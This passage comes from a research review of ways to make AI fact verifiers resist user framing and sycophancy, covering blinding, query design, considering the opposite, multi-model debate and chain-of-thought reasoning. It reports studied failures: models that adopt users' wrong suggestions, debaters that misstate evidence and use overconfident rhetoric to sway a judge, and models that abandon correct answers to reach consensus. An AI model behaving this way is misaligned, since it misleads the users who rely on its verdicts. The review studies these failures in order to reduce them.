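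Models also leave clues when they do the redacting. In the race and gender experiment, GPT-4.1's own redactions never stated the person's gender, but between 18% and 33% of them revealed it through pronouns. Similarly, a redacted prompt for a fact verifier could still reveal the user's opinion through the word "confirm", as in "Confirm that Shakira is Canadian". Blinding also doesn't remove loaded wording and presuppositions inside the claim, which need the methods in the previous two sections.

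The most serious risk is throwing away evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested this partly on a fact-verification dataset, EX-FEVER, with four small models. When a model had given a wrong verdict, they showed it a passage that supported the right one. The passage corrected 80% to 87% of the errors when it was presented as a reference note, but only 46% to 66% when "I think" was put in front of it. So a verifier should keep the user's evidence but remove the wording that presents it as the user's opinion. All of the passages supported the right verdict, so the test did not measure how often a false one would have misled the models.

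Suppose a user writes, "I'm certain Shakira is Canadian. My cousin saw her take the citizenship oath, and this government page lists her name."

| Part of the message | What the verifier does with it |
|---|---|
| Shakira is Canadian | Sends it to the blinded call as the claim |
| "I'm certain" | Leaves it out |
| The cousin's story | Treats it as a lead and searches for a record of the ceremony |
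| The government page | Opens the page itself and adds it to the search results, without noting who supplied it |

Opening the page guards against invented quotations. The verifier still needs its own search, because people tend to send sources that agree with them.

Christian and Mazor acknowledge that their method adds computation and delay, since the original model has to wait for its copy before answering. A fact verifier can avoid much of this. If the website has one box for the claim and another for comments, the program can withhold the comments without an extra model call. A free-form message needs a call to extract the claim and perhaps another to write the reply. Both calls are short and would probably take less computation and time than searching the web and reading the results.

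## Neutral and varied search queries

Blinding keeps the user's opinion out of the search, but loaded wording and presuppositions in the claim can still enter the query and bring back documents with the same slant. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) points out that standard retrieval methods aim for relevance and don't limit how one-sided the results can be. The slant can also come from earlier in a conversation. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) traced about 80% of the terms in chatbots' first queries to the conversation history, using chats donated by 613 users.

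### Searching with an imagined fact-check

HerO, a fact verifier built from open models, came second in the 2024 AVeriTeC competition. *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (Yoon, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes how HerO works. A language model first writes hypothetical fact-checking articles about the claim, and the program searches for documents that resemble these articles instead of searching with the claim itself. The made-up articles may be better queries than a short claim because they look more like the documents the program needs. A model then writes questions that the retrieved evidence answers, and another model call produces a verdict from the claim, questions and answers.

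Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, tested what happens when these passages are slanted. They ran a version of HerO based on Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) on 500 AVeriTeC claims. In three conditions they asked for passages that supported the claim, refuted it, or gave a balanced view. One claim was that Sean Connery had refused, in a letter to Steve Jobs, to appear in an Apple commercial. The supporting passage cited a biography of Jobs as revealing that Apple had approached Connery. The refuting passage called the story a popular myth. (The letter came from a satirical website.)

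| Passages | Supported | Refuted | AVeriTeC score | Claims with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original HerO prompt | 28.4% | 66.8% | 0.518 | 5 |
| For the claim | 32.4% | 62.8% | 0.480 | 94 |
| Against the claim | 28.4% | 66.0% | 0.490 | 2 |
| Balanced | 28.2% | 66.8% | 0.522 | 2 |

The slant clearly changed the evidence. Bakke and Heggelund measured the overlap between two searches by dividing the number of documents that both found by the number that either found. The overlap was 0.42 between the supporting and refuting passages, and 0.56 between the refuting and balanced ones. If two searches return equally many documents, these figures mean that 28% to 41% of each search's documents were missing from the other, which is less than the "about half" that Bakke and Heggelund describe as unique to each condition.

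The verdicts changed much less. Supporting passages moved a net 20 claims from "refuted" to "supported", and refuting passages did not increase the number of "refuted" verdicts. With balanced passages, the model judged only two more claims correctly than with the original prompt, which already allowed it to argue either way.

Bakke and Heggelund conclude that verdicts are robust to differences in the evidence, but they compared only the totals for each verdict. Flips in opposite directions cancel out in those totals, so the flip rate could be much higher than 4%. They also traced one false claim, about a US congressman and hospice fraud, through all four conditions. The verdict was "conflicting evidence" with supporting passages, "not enough evidence" with the original prompt, and "refuted" with the other two. They chose this claim because its verdicts differed, so it doesn't show how often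 verdicts differ in general.

The experiment may also understate the effect of slanted queries in ordinary use. Every condition searched the same fixed collection of documents, and the model that chose the verdict always read the claim in its original wording.

The model sometimes refused to argue for a claim. Asked to support "5G causes COVID-19", it replied that it could not assist. Refusals affected 94 claims but made up only 214 of the 4,000 supporting passages, so most of those claims still had usable passages. The model almost never refused to argue against a claim, so a search for both sides could become one-sided without anyone noticing. This would matter most for a sensitive claim that is true. A program could guard against the problem by detecting refusals and searching with a plain version of the claim instead.

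### Four ways to write the queries

The table shows what four designs might search for if a user entered "Unbelievable but true: Shakira is CANADIAN!"

| Design | Example queries |
|---|---|
| Neutral question | What is Shakira's nationality? |
| Paired queries | Evidence that Shakira is Canadian; evidence that Shakira is not Canadian |
| Several paraphrases | Shakira citizenship; Shakira country of birth; is Shakira from Canada |
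| Further search after a first verdict | Shakira Canadian citizenship record |

**A neutral question** removes the framing, much as neutral rewriting does, and asks for the disputed fact. An open question is safer than "Is Shakira Canadian?", which keeps the disputed word in the query and could favour pages that contain it.

**Paired queries** search for evidence on each side of a claim. In *Contradiction to Consensus* (2026), a model writes a negated version of each claim, and the program searches Wikipedia, PubMed and Google with both versions. The negated version doesn't always contradict the original. In one of the paper's examples, "5% of perinatal mortality is due to low birth weight" becomes "95% of perinatal mortality is not due to low birth weight", which means the same thing. In another, "A deficiency of vitamin B12 increases homocysteine" becomes "A surplus of vitamin B12 decreases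 homocysteine", and both could be true. In such cases the second query may just be another search for supporting evidence.

Adding "evidence against" to the claim avoids this problem, but an ordinary search tool may match documents by topic regardless of which side they take. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026) covers search models that accept instructions such as "Find evidence refuting".

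Searching with **several paraphrases** of a claim reduces the influence of any one wording. In *Towards Robust Fact-Checking*, Trinh, Nguyen and Hy (2025) split a claim into parts and have a model write several queries for each part, using synonyms and different angles. The program fetches ten results per query, discards publishers with poor credibility ratings, and reads the full text of the top remaining source. A model then extracts the relevant passages.

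Other systems merge the ranked lists first. A common formula gives document $d$ the score

$$\text{score}(d) = \sum_{q} \frac{1}{60 + r_q(d)},$$

where $r_q(d)$ is the number of results above $d$ for query $q$, and the sum covers only the queries that found it. A page that tops one list and appears in no other scores $1/60 \approx 0.017$. A page in tenth place on three lists scores $3/69 \approx 0.043$ and ranks higher, so a page that only one slanted wording finds will tend to drop. This fails if all the paraphrases share the slant. Many systems also re-rank the merged results by how well they match the claim, and if that step uses the user's original wording, the framing gets back in.

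A further search can help the verifier fill gaps in the evidence. In *PASS-FC* (Zhuang, 2025), a model writes one narrow and one broad query, receives ten Google results for each, and gives a verdict. If the verdict is "contradicted" or "inconclusive", the model can search again, restrict the search to credible websites, add up to two other languages, or reread the same evidence. The program stops after two rounds.

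In this set-up, a verdict of "supported" never triggers a second round of searching, even when the model has wrongly supported a claim because a slanted query returned only pages that agree with it. A verifier meant to resist framing should use the same rule for "supported" and "refuted" verdicts when deciding whether to search again.

### What query variety adds by itself

Both systems do many things besides varying their queries, so their overall scores are weak evidence of how much the varied queries help. The table shows tests with GPT-4o-mini that changed only the search step. Scores are macro F1, from 0 to 100, and the PASS-FC figures are averages over five datasets.

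| System | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASS-FC | Structured queries instead of plain questions | 73.1 | 74.0 |
| PASS-FC | Other languages in every second round, instead of rarely | 74.0 | 75.5 |
| Trinh and colleagues, two-step claims | Three queries instead of one | 47.2 | 60.0 |
| Trinh and colleagues, two-step claims | Five queries instead of three | 60.0 | 53.8 |
| Trinh and colleagues, scientific claims | Three queries instead of one | 46.2 | 77.0 |

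In PASS-FC, attaching the right date to each claim added 1.5 points, more than structured queries did. Its closest test of query variety was searching in other languages, which increased the running time by about 10%. The foreign-language queries meant nearly the same as the others but retrieved noticeably different documents.

The very large gains in the other system may come partly from reading more sources, because Trinh and colleagues read one source per query, so three queries also meant three sources instead of one. Their program returns "not supported" when evidence is insufficient, so reading only one source would make it more likely to mislabel true claims. A fairer test would compare three sources from one query with one source from each of three queries. The samples were also small, at 100 claims per dataset.

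The same paper reports a 12.3% improvement for the whole system over earlier methods. Averaged over all seven tests, its published scores are 0.62 for the system and 0.58 for the best earlier method, an improvement closer to 6%. With a single query, the system did worse than the same model answering from memory on both kinds of claim in the table.

None of these tests reworded a claim, so nobody has shown that varied queries lower the flip rate.

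### How much better queries could help

A better query helps only if the collection contains the evidence, the original query missed it, and the model then judges it correctly. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) measured these steps separately in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, using a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on 293 claims from FEVER, a harder version of FEVER, and AVeriTeC.

They first gave the program tiny collections containing little except the annotators' evidence. A single search retrieved all the evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The program still got 62 of those 228 claims wrong, including 56 for which it returned a wrong verdict despite having all the evidence. Some of these errors came from the program's safeguards. For example, a rule that checked who had said what blocked a correct verdict because the claim that a virus case "had been declared"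 contained a reporting verb.

They then used all of Wikipedia and AVeriTeC's full web collections. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, depending on the dataset, and errors on claims with evidence rose to 90.

| Where the annotators' evidence was | Errors |
|---|---|
| Not in the collection | 37 |
| In the collection, but the search missed it | 28 |
| Found, but dropped before the verdict | 3 |
| In front of the model, which still chose wrongly | 20 |
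| Technical failure | 2 |

Better queries could most directly fix the 28 errors in the second row. With complete evidence in the tiny AVeriTeC collections, which were made up of the annotators' short answers, the program was right about 73% of the time. At that rate, finding all the missing evidence would correct roughly 20 verdicts, or about 7 points of accuracy over the 293 claims. The actual gain could be larger, because other queries might find useful pages that the annotators never cited, or smaller, because real web pages are harder to judge than short answers.

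In practice, extra searches achieved much less than that. One method planned up to three questions, then searched again for any it could not answer. This changed the evidence for about four in five claims, but it corrected 18 verdicts and made 16 correct ones wrong. A simpler method had the model check whether the evidence was sufficient before searching again. This changed the score by +1 to +4 points in one run and by −2 to +3 in another. On 714 further Wikipedia claims, a model that chose its own searches did no better than a single search (a difference of −1.5 points, with a 95% interval from −5.2 to +2.1).

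Differences this small are hard to interpret because repeating the single search changed 32 of 293 verdicts, even though the model received identical input for all but one claim.

These claims had no deliberately loaded versions. Leite and colleagues found that rhetorical wording harms retrieval, so queries probably cause a larger share of the errors on loaded claims than on these, and neutral queries could help more with loaded claims.

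Even so, models often answer incorrectly after finding the opposing evidence. In Xiao and Yu's fictional worlds, when the misleading document came first, MiniMax M2.5 gave the wrong answer in 66% of the trials where it had opened the document supporting the right answer. Claude Opus 5 never did so in 58 such trials. Instructions to look for opposing evidence or read both sides did not reliably improve accuracy, and some models opened more opposing documents yet became less accurate.

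### Cost, irrelevant pages and false balance

The 2025 AVeriTeC competition allowed one minute per claim. The winning system took about 54 seconds, which left almost no time for a second round, while Yoon and colleagues' updated HerO took 29. In tests by Pavlíček and colleagues, a single search used about one model call per claim, the method that planned questions used 4.6, and the model that chose its own searches used eight to eleven.

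More queries also bring in more irrelevant pages. When Zhuang kept more search results per query, the program found more of the relevant evidence, but its verdicts got worse beyond ten results. Related pages that don't settle a claim may do more harm than irrelevant ones. Of the 65 Wikipedia claims labelled "not enough information", Pavlíček and colleagues' single search got 49 right with the tiny collections and only 14 with all of Wikipedia. Almost all the errors with the larger collection were verdicts of "supported" or "refuted". Nobody checked whether some of those verdicts were justified, but the model seems to have found pages on the right subject and treated them as stronger evidence than they were.

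Paired queries can also create false balance. A search tool returns its best matches even when they are all poor, so "evidence that Shakira is Canadian" might return a joke post and a badly researched quiz. If the program reserves half the results for each side, these will appear alongside reliable biographies, and the model may return "conflicting evidence" on a settled question.

A narrow definition of conflict can prevent some of this. *OpenFC* (2026) reserves "conflicting evidence" for cases where credible evidence materially disagrees. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) treats disagreement as uncertainty when the sources are similarly credible. *CoVer* (2026) adds a check that rejects apparent support that merely quotes a claim or rumour. But CoVer runs this check only before a "supported" verdict and labels claims that fail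 it "refuted", so a true claim with weak sources could be labelled false.

Filtering by publisher is cruder. In Trinh and colleagues' system, fewer than 10% of the links for two-step claims passed the credibility filter. The filter also removes publishers rated simply "left" or "right", however accurate they are, and its ratings cover few international or specialist sources. Using several queries does not remove a search engine's bias toward certain sites. Amani and colleagues found that Reddit and YouTube dominated the results in ChatGPT and Grok but were absent from Claude's.

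It seems better to search for evidence both for and against a claim without reserving a share of the evidence for each side. If the search for support finds only a joke post, the verifier can report that it found no credible support and judge the claim on the remaining evidence.

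## Arguing the opposite side, alone or in a debate between models

A model can have good evidence on both sides of a claim and still choose the wrong side. Some researchers therefore make the model consider the opposite answer, or have a second model argue for it. The idea comes from research on human judgement. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the Opposite*, asked supporters and opponents of the death penalty to assess studies of whether it deters murder. Telling people to be fair and unbiased did little, but they became less biased when they had to ask themselves how they would have rated the same study if its results had pointed the other way.

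### Reversing the user's opinion in five steps

Bhalla and Gligorić turned this idea into a prompt for language models. They tested it on DebateQA, a set of contentious yes/no questions, and added a nudge from the user after each question. The prompt contains ten worked examples, each with five steps. In one example, the user asks whether the human carbon footprint is the main reason for global warming and adds, "It is certainly the case."

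| Step | Question for the model | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user suggests the claim is true. What do I think? | No |
| 2 | What would I answer if the user had suggested the opposite? | Yes |
| 3 | Which side is more plausible, from general knowledge? | Yes |
| 4 | What would I answer if I ignored the user's assumption? | Yes |
| 5 | What is my final answer, having considered both? | Yes |

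The model then receives a new question and nudge, and fills in the same five steps.

In all ten examples, the answer in step 1 contradicts the user and the answer in step 2 contradicts the reversed suggestion. The final answer disagrees with the user in five examples and agrees in the other five. But because step 1 always contradicts the user, the examples demonstrate pushing back as well as considering the opposite, which might encourage over-correction. Two examples also use questions with no clear yes or no answer, such as whether outsourcing is "ethical or exploitative".

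For comparison, Bhalla and Gligorić tried a plain instruction not to be sycophantic or let the user's premise influence the answer. The five-step prompt includes the same warning. No condition used the ten examples without the steps, or the steps without the reversal, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect comes from considering the opposite.

The plain instruction backfired in some models. Llama agreed with users more than it had without any instruction, and Claude Haiku disagreed with them more. Bhalla and Gligorić say in one passage that Claude Opus over-corrected and in another that it was only partly corrected. The instruction helped least when the user sounded certain, which is when models were usually most sycophantic.

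The five-step prompt did much better. The table shows SWAY scores for cases where the user claimed certainty. A positive score means the model answers yes more often when the user leans toward yes. The middle column averages the published scores for four kinds of sentence, including plain statements and leading questions.

| Model | No mitigation | Five-step prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.66 | 0.06 |
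| Mistral Large 3 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.46 | −0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.35 | −0.37 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.81 | 0.37 |

Bhalla and Gligorić report a larger fall for Opus, from 1.40 to 0.02, but don't state which condition the 1.40 comes from. The closest published score is 1.39, for the sentence "Consider that it is certainly the case." If that is the source, they compared the score for the model's worst kind of sentence with an average. A score of 1.39 means that Opus said yes about 24 times as often when the user leaned toward yes as when the user leaned toward no. The average of 0.45 means about 2.8 times as often. Even starting from that average, the prompt removed nearly all of the effect.

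Haiku already leaned against users who claimed certainty, and the prompt hardly changed that, but it made Haiku over-correct with less confident users. When the user said something was "probably" the case or not, Haiku's average score went from about 0 to −0.24, meaning it said yes only 57% as often when the user leaned toward yes as when the user leaned toward no. Gemma, by far the smallest of the six models, still said yes about 2.3 times as often when the user claimed to be certain of a yes as when the user claimed to be certain of a no.

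The same ten examples also reduced sycophancy for most models on moral judgements and on choosing the better of two answers. But on the answer-choice task, Haiku over-corrected again, and the prompt made Gemma more sycophantic at the middle level of confidence.

A model that always gives the same answer would also score 0, so Bhalla and Gligorić checked the mix of answers. Under the five-step prompt, the four models they report figures for answered yes between 53.5% and 65.2% of the time when the user was hesitant, so none of the four always gave the same answer. However, a model that answered at random would also pass this check.

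They also checked whether Claude Sonnet still responded to evidence by adding a paragraph of facts for or against to 100 questions. When the user leaned toward yes, Sonnet answered yes 42–43% of the time without evidence, 57–59% with supporting evidence and 28–32% with opposing evidence. Every condition used the five-step prompt, so the test doesn't show whether Sonnet would have responded more strongly without it. It might have, because the anti-sycophancy prompts that Shapira and colleagues tested made models less likely to accept credible sources.

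None of the three tasks had correct answers, so the results don't measure the accuracy of verdicts. Blinding also seems safer for handling a stated belief in fact verification, since an opinion the model hasn't seen can't influence its verdict. Considering the opposite may be more useful for framing that the program can't easily remove. Given the question about the Canadian singer Shakira, a model could list the evidence that would be likely if she were not Canadian.

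### Two debaters and a moderator

A verifier can also give the opposite side to a second model. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Debating Truth*, built a system called DebateCV, which works as follows:

1. One model argues that the claim is true and another argues that it is false. Both receive the same evidence.
2. In each round, the supporter speaks first and the opponent replies.
3. A third model, the moderator, summarises the round and decides whether the arguments are still changing. If they are, the debate continues.
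4. When the debate ends, the moderator returns one of the four AVeriTeC verdicts with a justification.

One claim was that the US Senate confirmed Amy Coney Barrett as a Supreme Court justice on 26 October 2020. The evidence mentioned both 26 and 27 October, and a single model returned "conflicting evidence". In the debate, the supporter cited the Senate vote on the 26th. The opponent argued that "confirmed" could refer to the 27th, when she took up her duties. The moderator replied that the claim was about the confirmation and returned "supported". The debate cleared up the confusion, but the opponent made a strained argument because its role required it to disagree.

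He, Li and colleagues tested the system on 500 AVeriTeC claims. The table gives accuracy with the annotators' evidence and with evidence from an automatic search. In the debates, GPT-4o-mini played both debaters, and the model in the table was the moderator.

| Method | Model | Annotators' evidence | Retrieved evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | GPT-4o | 64.2% | 52.2% |
| Vote of three | GPT-4o | 71.2% | 54.4% |
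| Two models cooperating | GPT-4o | 75.2% | 57.0% |
| Debate | GPT-4o | 75.8% | 57.4% |
| One model | Llama 3.1 8B | 61.4% | 45.6% |
| Debate | Llama 3.1 8B | 68.6% | 53.4% |
| One model, fine-tuned | Llama 3.1 8B | 80.4% | 70.2% |
| Debate, fine-tuned moderator | Llama 3.1 8B | 83.4% | 72.0% |

With GPT-4o, debate did far better than a single model but classified only two or three more claims correctly than two cooperating models. Most of the gain over the single model therefore seems to come from making several model calls, whether or not the models take opposing sides. However, the debaters were weaker than GPT-4o, and stronger ones might have added more. The gain for Llama might overstate the benefit of debate, because the moderator could read GPT-4o-mini's analysis of the evidence and the single Llama model could not.

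The fine-tuned debate system scored highest, but its moderator also had more training than the single model. The moderator first learned from debates it had judged correctly, and then from its own errors paired with corrected justifications. Without the second stage, the debate system scored 67.2% on retrieved evidence, below the fine-tuned single model's score.

The fully trained moderator was also right on 65.0% of the claims when no model in the debate had evidence. Most AVeriTeC claims are refuted, so the moderator may have learned to reject the kinds of claims that fact-checkers choose, in addition to using facts the models had already learned. A moderator that judges a claim partly by how it sounds could be especially sensitive to loaded wording.

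Before training, the Llama moderator wrongly returned "conflicting evidence" for 26.2% of the claims that had another label, compared with 12.6% for the single model. Paired search queries can create the same kind of false balance. Training reduced the moderator's rate to 1.5%.

### Tool-MAD and its two search tools

*Tool-MAD* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the debaters different sources of evidence. One searches a collection of Wikipedia articles and the other searches the web, and each receives three documents per search. In the first round, they check the claim independently. In later rounds, each one reads the other's previous answer, can change its search query, and answers again from the new documents.

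The debate ends when the two verdicts match and both answers pass automatic checks that they follow from the documents and address the claim. If that hasn't happened after three rounds, a judge model decides. The prompt describes the goal as reaching a consensus, and neither debater has to defend a particular side.

The table shows accuracy with GPT-4o-mini on 200 claims from each of four datasets. FaVIQ, the only one not introduced earlier, contains claims based on questions people ask online.

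| Method | FEVER | FEVEROUS | FaVIQ | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no search | 62.0% | 37.0% | 56.0% | 33.0% |
| Debate, no search | 71.0% | 36.5% | 68.0% | 36.0% |
| Debate, one search beforehand | 72.0% | 66.0% | 75.5% | 58.5% |
| Tool-MAD | 73.0% | 71.5% | 77.5% | 62.0% |

Evidence raised scores the most. Debate without search raised the average by about 6 points, and adding a single search raised it by another 15. Tool-MAD scored 3 points higher than that version, but with 200 claims per dataset, the margin of error on each score is about 6 points either way.

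Further tests by Jeong and colleagues also suggest that Tool-MAD's gains come largely from the evidence its debaters retrieve. When they ran the procedure without search tools, it averaged 52%. Giving both debaters the same tool raised this to about 63%, and giving them different tools raised it to 71%. Letting them rewrite their queries in response to each other added between 0 and 2.5 points.

No baseline has a single model read the results of both searches, which would be the most useful comparison. The closest baseline is a single model that searches Wikipedia, but it averaged only 44%, worse than the same model without search. Since its accuracy fell when it had access to evidence, this baseline may have some other fault, so it's a poor measure of what debate adds.

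### Whether opposition adds anything

*ART* comes closer to testing opposition alone, because its models argue without retrieved evidence. In this system, by Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *ART*, one model writes arguments for and against a claim. A judge rates the strength of each argument from 0 to 1, and then chooses the more persuasive argument in every opposing pair. A statistical model converts these wins into a second rating $\theta$, using the rule that argument $a$ beats argument $b$ with probability

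$$\frac{\theta_a}{\theta_a + \theta_b}.$$

The final strength is the average of the two ratings. In the main tests there was only one argument on each side, so the winner's $\theta$ is 1 and the loser's is 0. If both arguments start at 0.6, the winner rises to 0.8 and the loser falls to 0.3. If the claim itself started at 0.5, ART's formula raises it to 0.75 when the supporting argument wins, and the verdict is "true". When the attacking argument wins, the claim falls to 0.25, so a single judgement about which argument is more persuasive decides the verdict.

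Wadhwa and colleagues tested ART on true/false statements adapted from medical exams, general-knowledge questions and common misconceptions. With Llama 3.3 70B in every role, ART scored 69.0%, 75.8% and 79.4%, compared with 76.0%, 81.0% and 81.6% when the same model answered directly. Smaller models usually gained from ART when the 70B model was the judge, but none of those combinations beat asking the 70B model directly.

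Debate's gains may also come from using more computation. DebateCV costs about 3.4 times as much per claim as a single model. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* compares ways of using extra computation on 300 AVeriTeC claims. Each procedure received the same passages, a mixture of the annotators' evidence and passages about other claims.

In one procedure, the Tribunal, an advocate and a challenger quote passages for or against the claim. Code checks that the quotations are genuine. An auditor then judges what each one shows, without knowing who proposed it or for which side, and code derives the verdict. The advocate and challenger never answer each other, so this tests opposing roles but not rebuttal. The models were versions of Qwen 3.5 with 9 or 27 billion parameters.

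| Procedure | Correct, out of 300 | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, 9B | 186 | 3,754 |
| One judge, 27B | 156 | 3,824 |
| Vote of five, 9B | 196 | 18,678 |
| Tribunal, 9B | 164 | 17,244 |
| 9B judge, overruled whenever the Tribunal decides | 195 | about 21,000 |

Asking the same model five times worked as well as adding the Tribunal to a single judge, and used slightly fewer tokens. On its own, the Tribunal did worse than the judge because it declined to decide on 132 claims, including 63 that the judge had got right. The larger judge also lost points mainly by declining to decide. That may be partly because the researchers had developed the instructions with the 9B model.

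Using an auditor of a different size changed whether the verdict was correct on about 20% of claims, compared with 8% to 10% for the advocate and challenger. The Tribunal therefore behaves much like a second judge that reads one quotation at a time.

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, are more optimistic about debate, as long as the debaters don't compete. One of their tasks was to detect errors in fact checks that GPT-4 had written. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B scored 78.7 and 82.3 alone. The score fell to 63.8 when each had to defend an assigned side, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but rose to 85.1 when they had to add missing evidence and concede good points.

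These are F2 scores, which penalise missed errors more than false alarms. With precision $P$ and recall $R$,

$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P + R}.$$

A program can get a high F2 score despite raising many false alarms. If half of the fact checks contained an error, a program that flagged all of them would score 83. On F1, which weighs precision and recall equally, the gain nearly disappears. In a single run, the two models scored 75.8 and 76.9 alone, and cooperative debate scored 75.1 or 77.4, depending on which model was the judge.

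On average across three error-detection tasks, cooperative debate beat repeated sampling from one model when both used a similar number of tokens. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the two models making different mistakes. The evidence suggests that extra documents help most and extra computation helps somewhat, while assigning opposite sides adds little by itself and can do harm. Combining different models may help further, but models from different developers can still make the same mistakes. In the 300-claim study, the larger Qwen judge and a judge from Google's Gemma family were both wrong on 124 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them.

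### Debate and framing invariance

These debate studies measured accuracy, but none gave a verifier the same claim in two framings, so none reports a flip rate. Bhalla and Gligorić measured the effect of framing but could not measure accuracy.

The closest result comes from the vote of five, in which the five readings differed only in the order of the passages. All five agreed on only 200 of the 300 claims. Any flip rate for a debate would have to be compared with the disagreement caused by reordering alone.

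Debate could help when the user states a belief, because the program assigns the sides and one debater will argue that Shakira is not Canadian however certain the user is. An opponent might also challenge a false presupposition that a single model would accept. But the moderator chooses between the two cases, and it may favour the user's side if it has read "I'm certain of it". Loaded wording would also reach every participant unless the program rewrote the claim first.

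A useful experiment would run counterfactual pairs through both a debate and a vote, with the same evidence and number of model calls, and compare flip rates and balanced accuracy. It should include true claims that the user doubts, since an opponent that must attack every claim could make the verifier reject more of these true claims.

### How a debate can introduce new bias

A debater with an assigned side argues for it whether or not the claim is true, so a judge learns no more from the fact that it argues than from a user's certainty. The judge can learn only from the evidence the debater finds. Chen and colleagues prove that competition therefore guarantees no improvement in the worst case, even with an ideal judge. Debate can still work when the correct side is easier to defend, and Chen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models were more persuasive when arguing for the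 correct answer.

Real judges can also do worse after hearing a debate than they would with no debate. In the competitive debates, Chen and colleagues found many false statements about the evidence or the task, and an overconfident tone meant to sway the judge. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) also lists judges being fooled by rhetoric as a known failure of debate. In a fact verifier, the debaters could introduce loaded wording of their own after the program has removed it from the claim.

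Checking quotations helps catch invented evidence but not irrelevant evidence. In one test, the Tribunal had to judge the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, using only passages about other claims. One passage, which had nothing to do with vegans, mentioned a prank website called React 365. The advocate and the challenger both quoted it accurately as evidence against the claim, the auditor agreed, and the Tribunal returned "refuted".

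The tone of a debate can also be a poor guide to how much the models disagree. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had groups of two or three models, including several versions of GPT-5.6, debate 50 opinion questions. The models reported strong agreement with the previous speaker in 71% to 96% of replies under friendly instructions, but in only 10% to 19% under hostile ones. Their final answers still matched their initial ones in 92% to 97% of comparisons. A moderator that took hostile replies as a sign of conflicting evidence could be reacting to the instructions.

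Speaking order also affects which answer a debate produces. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports debates among three models, one of which had received misinformation. The tasks included common-sense and ethical questions, but not fact verification. The group adopted the misinformed model's answer in 0% to 17% of cases when that model went first and in 24% to 62% when it went last.

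In DebateCV, the opponent of the claim always speaks last. If the moderator gives the last speaker extra weight, it will lean toward "refuted", which could raise accuracy on AVeriTeC. Running each debate in both orders would show whether this happens.

When debaters seek consensus, the main danger is that they agree too soon. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) found that models gave up correct answers to agree with one another on multiple-choice questions, and that groups of three resisted this better than pairs. In the debates in *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), a single round removed nearly all disagreement, and by the third round every wrong decision was unanimous. Most of the agreement came from giving the models a second chance to answer and showing them one another's verdicts, and little came from the arguments themselves.

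This is a particular concern for Tool-MAD, which prompts its debaters to seek consensus and can stop as soon as they agree. A safer design would record each model's verdict before the debate and let the models exchange quotations without revealing their verdicts. The verifier could then report any initial disagreement to the user, even if the models all agreed by the end.

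## Whether longer reasoning reduces or amplifies framing effects

Debates and votes use extra computation by calling models several times. A single model can also use more by writing out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Older models do this when prompted to think step by step, while developers train newer "reasoning models" to do it without being asked.

Longer reasoning might reduce framing effects by holding a model to the facts, because the model has to find a step that leads to each conclusion. It might also amplify them by giving the model room to justify the answer the user wants. That would be worse than a wrong verdict alone, since the user would also get a persuasive explanation for it.

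### Direct answers compared with chain of thought

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, tested both views on about 3,000 multiple-choice questions with a correct answer, such as maths problems and common misconceptions, and about 3,000 without one, such as moral dilemmas. They asked each question alone, with a user's suggestion ("I think the answer is…") or with an authority's ("A Stanford professor suggests…"). On questions with a correct answer, the suggested option was always wrong and different from the model's original answer. The model either answered at once or reasoned first.

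The table shows how often each model chose the suggested option on questions it had first answered correctly.

| Model | User, direct | User, reasoning | Professor, direct | Professor, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 38.29% | 8.19% | 83.89% | 20.67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.54% | 25.07% | 50.70% | 18.43% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.08% | 23.92% | 77.25% | 44.18% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.94% | 14.48% | 50.37% | 23.32% |
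| o3-mini | 5.45% | 1.33% | 21.78% | 11.63% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.08% | 17.23% | 15.99% | 25.09% |

Reasoning helped five of the six models, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the user about twice as often when it reasoned. Its low starting rate can't fully explain this, because o3-mini started lower and still improved. However, o3-mini always reasons internally, so even its "direct" answers involved some reasoning. All six models are old by now, and the newest came out in January 2025.

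A lower rate does not always mean a more stable answer, because the model may switch to a third option. With reasoning, Llama chose an option that was neither its original answer nor the suggested one in 31% to 37% of cases, compared with 4% to 5% without reasoning. Feng and colleagues regard these shifts as independent thinking. Some probably are, but a fact verifier that moves from "refuted" to "not enough evidence" has still changed its verdict. The original answer was also given without reasoning, so some of the shifts may come from reasoning itself rather than the suggestion.

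On questions without a correct answer, Feng and colleagues' counts show that a user's opinion swayed three of the six models more often when they reasoned. Among the answers the researchers could categorize, the rate rose from 32% to 46% for GPT-3.5, from 14% to 21% for Gemma and from 1% to 22% for Claude. These increases are exceptions to the researchers' claim that reasoning reduced sycophancy across all settings. Reasoning seems to protect less reliably against sycophancy when a question has no correct answer.

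### When the model's leaning shifts

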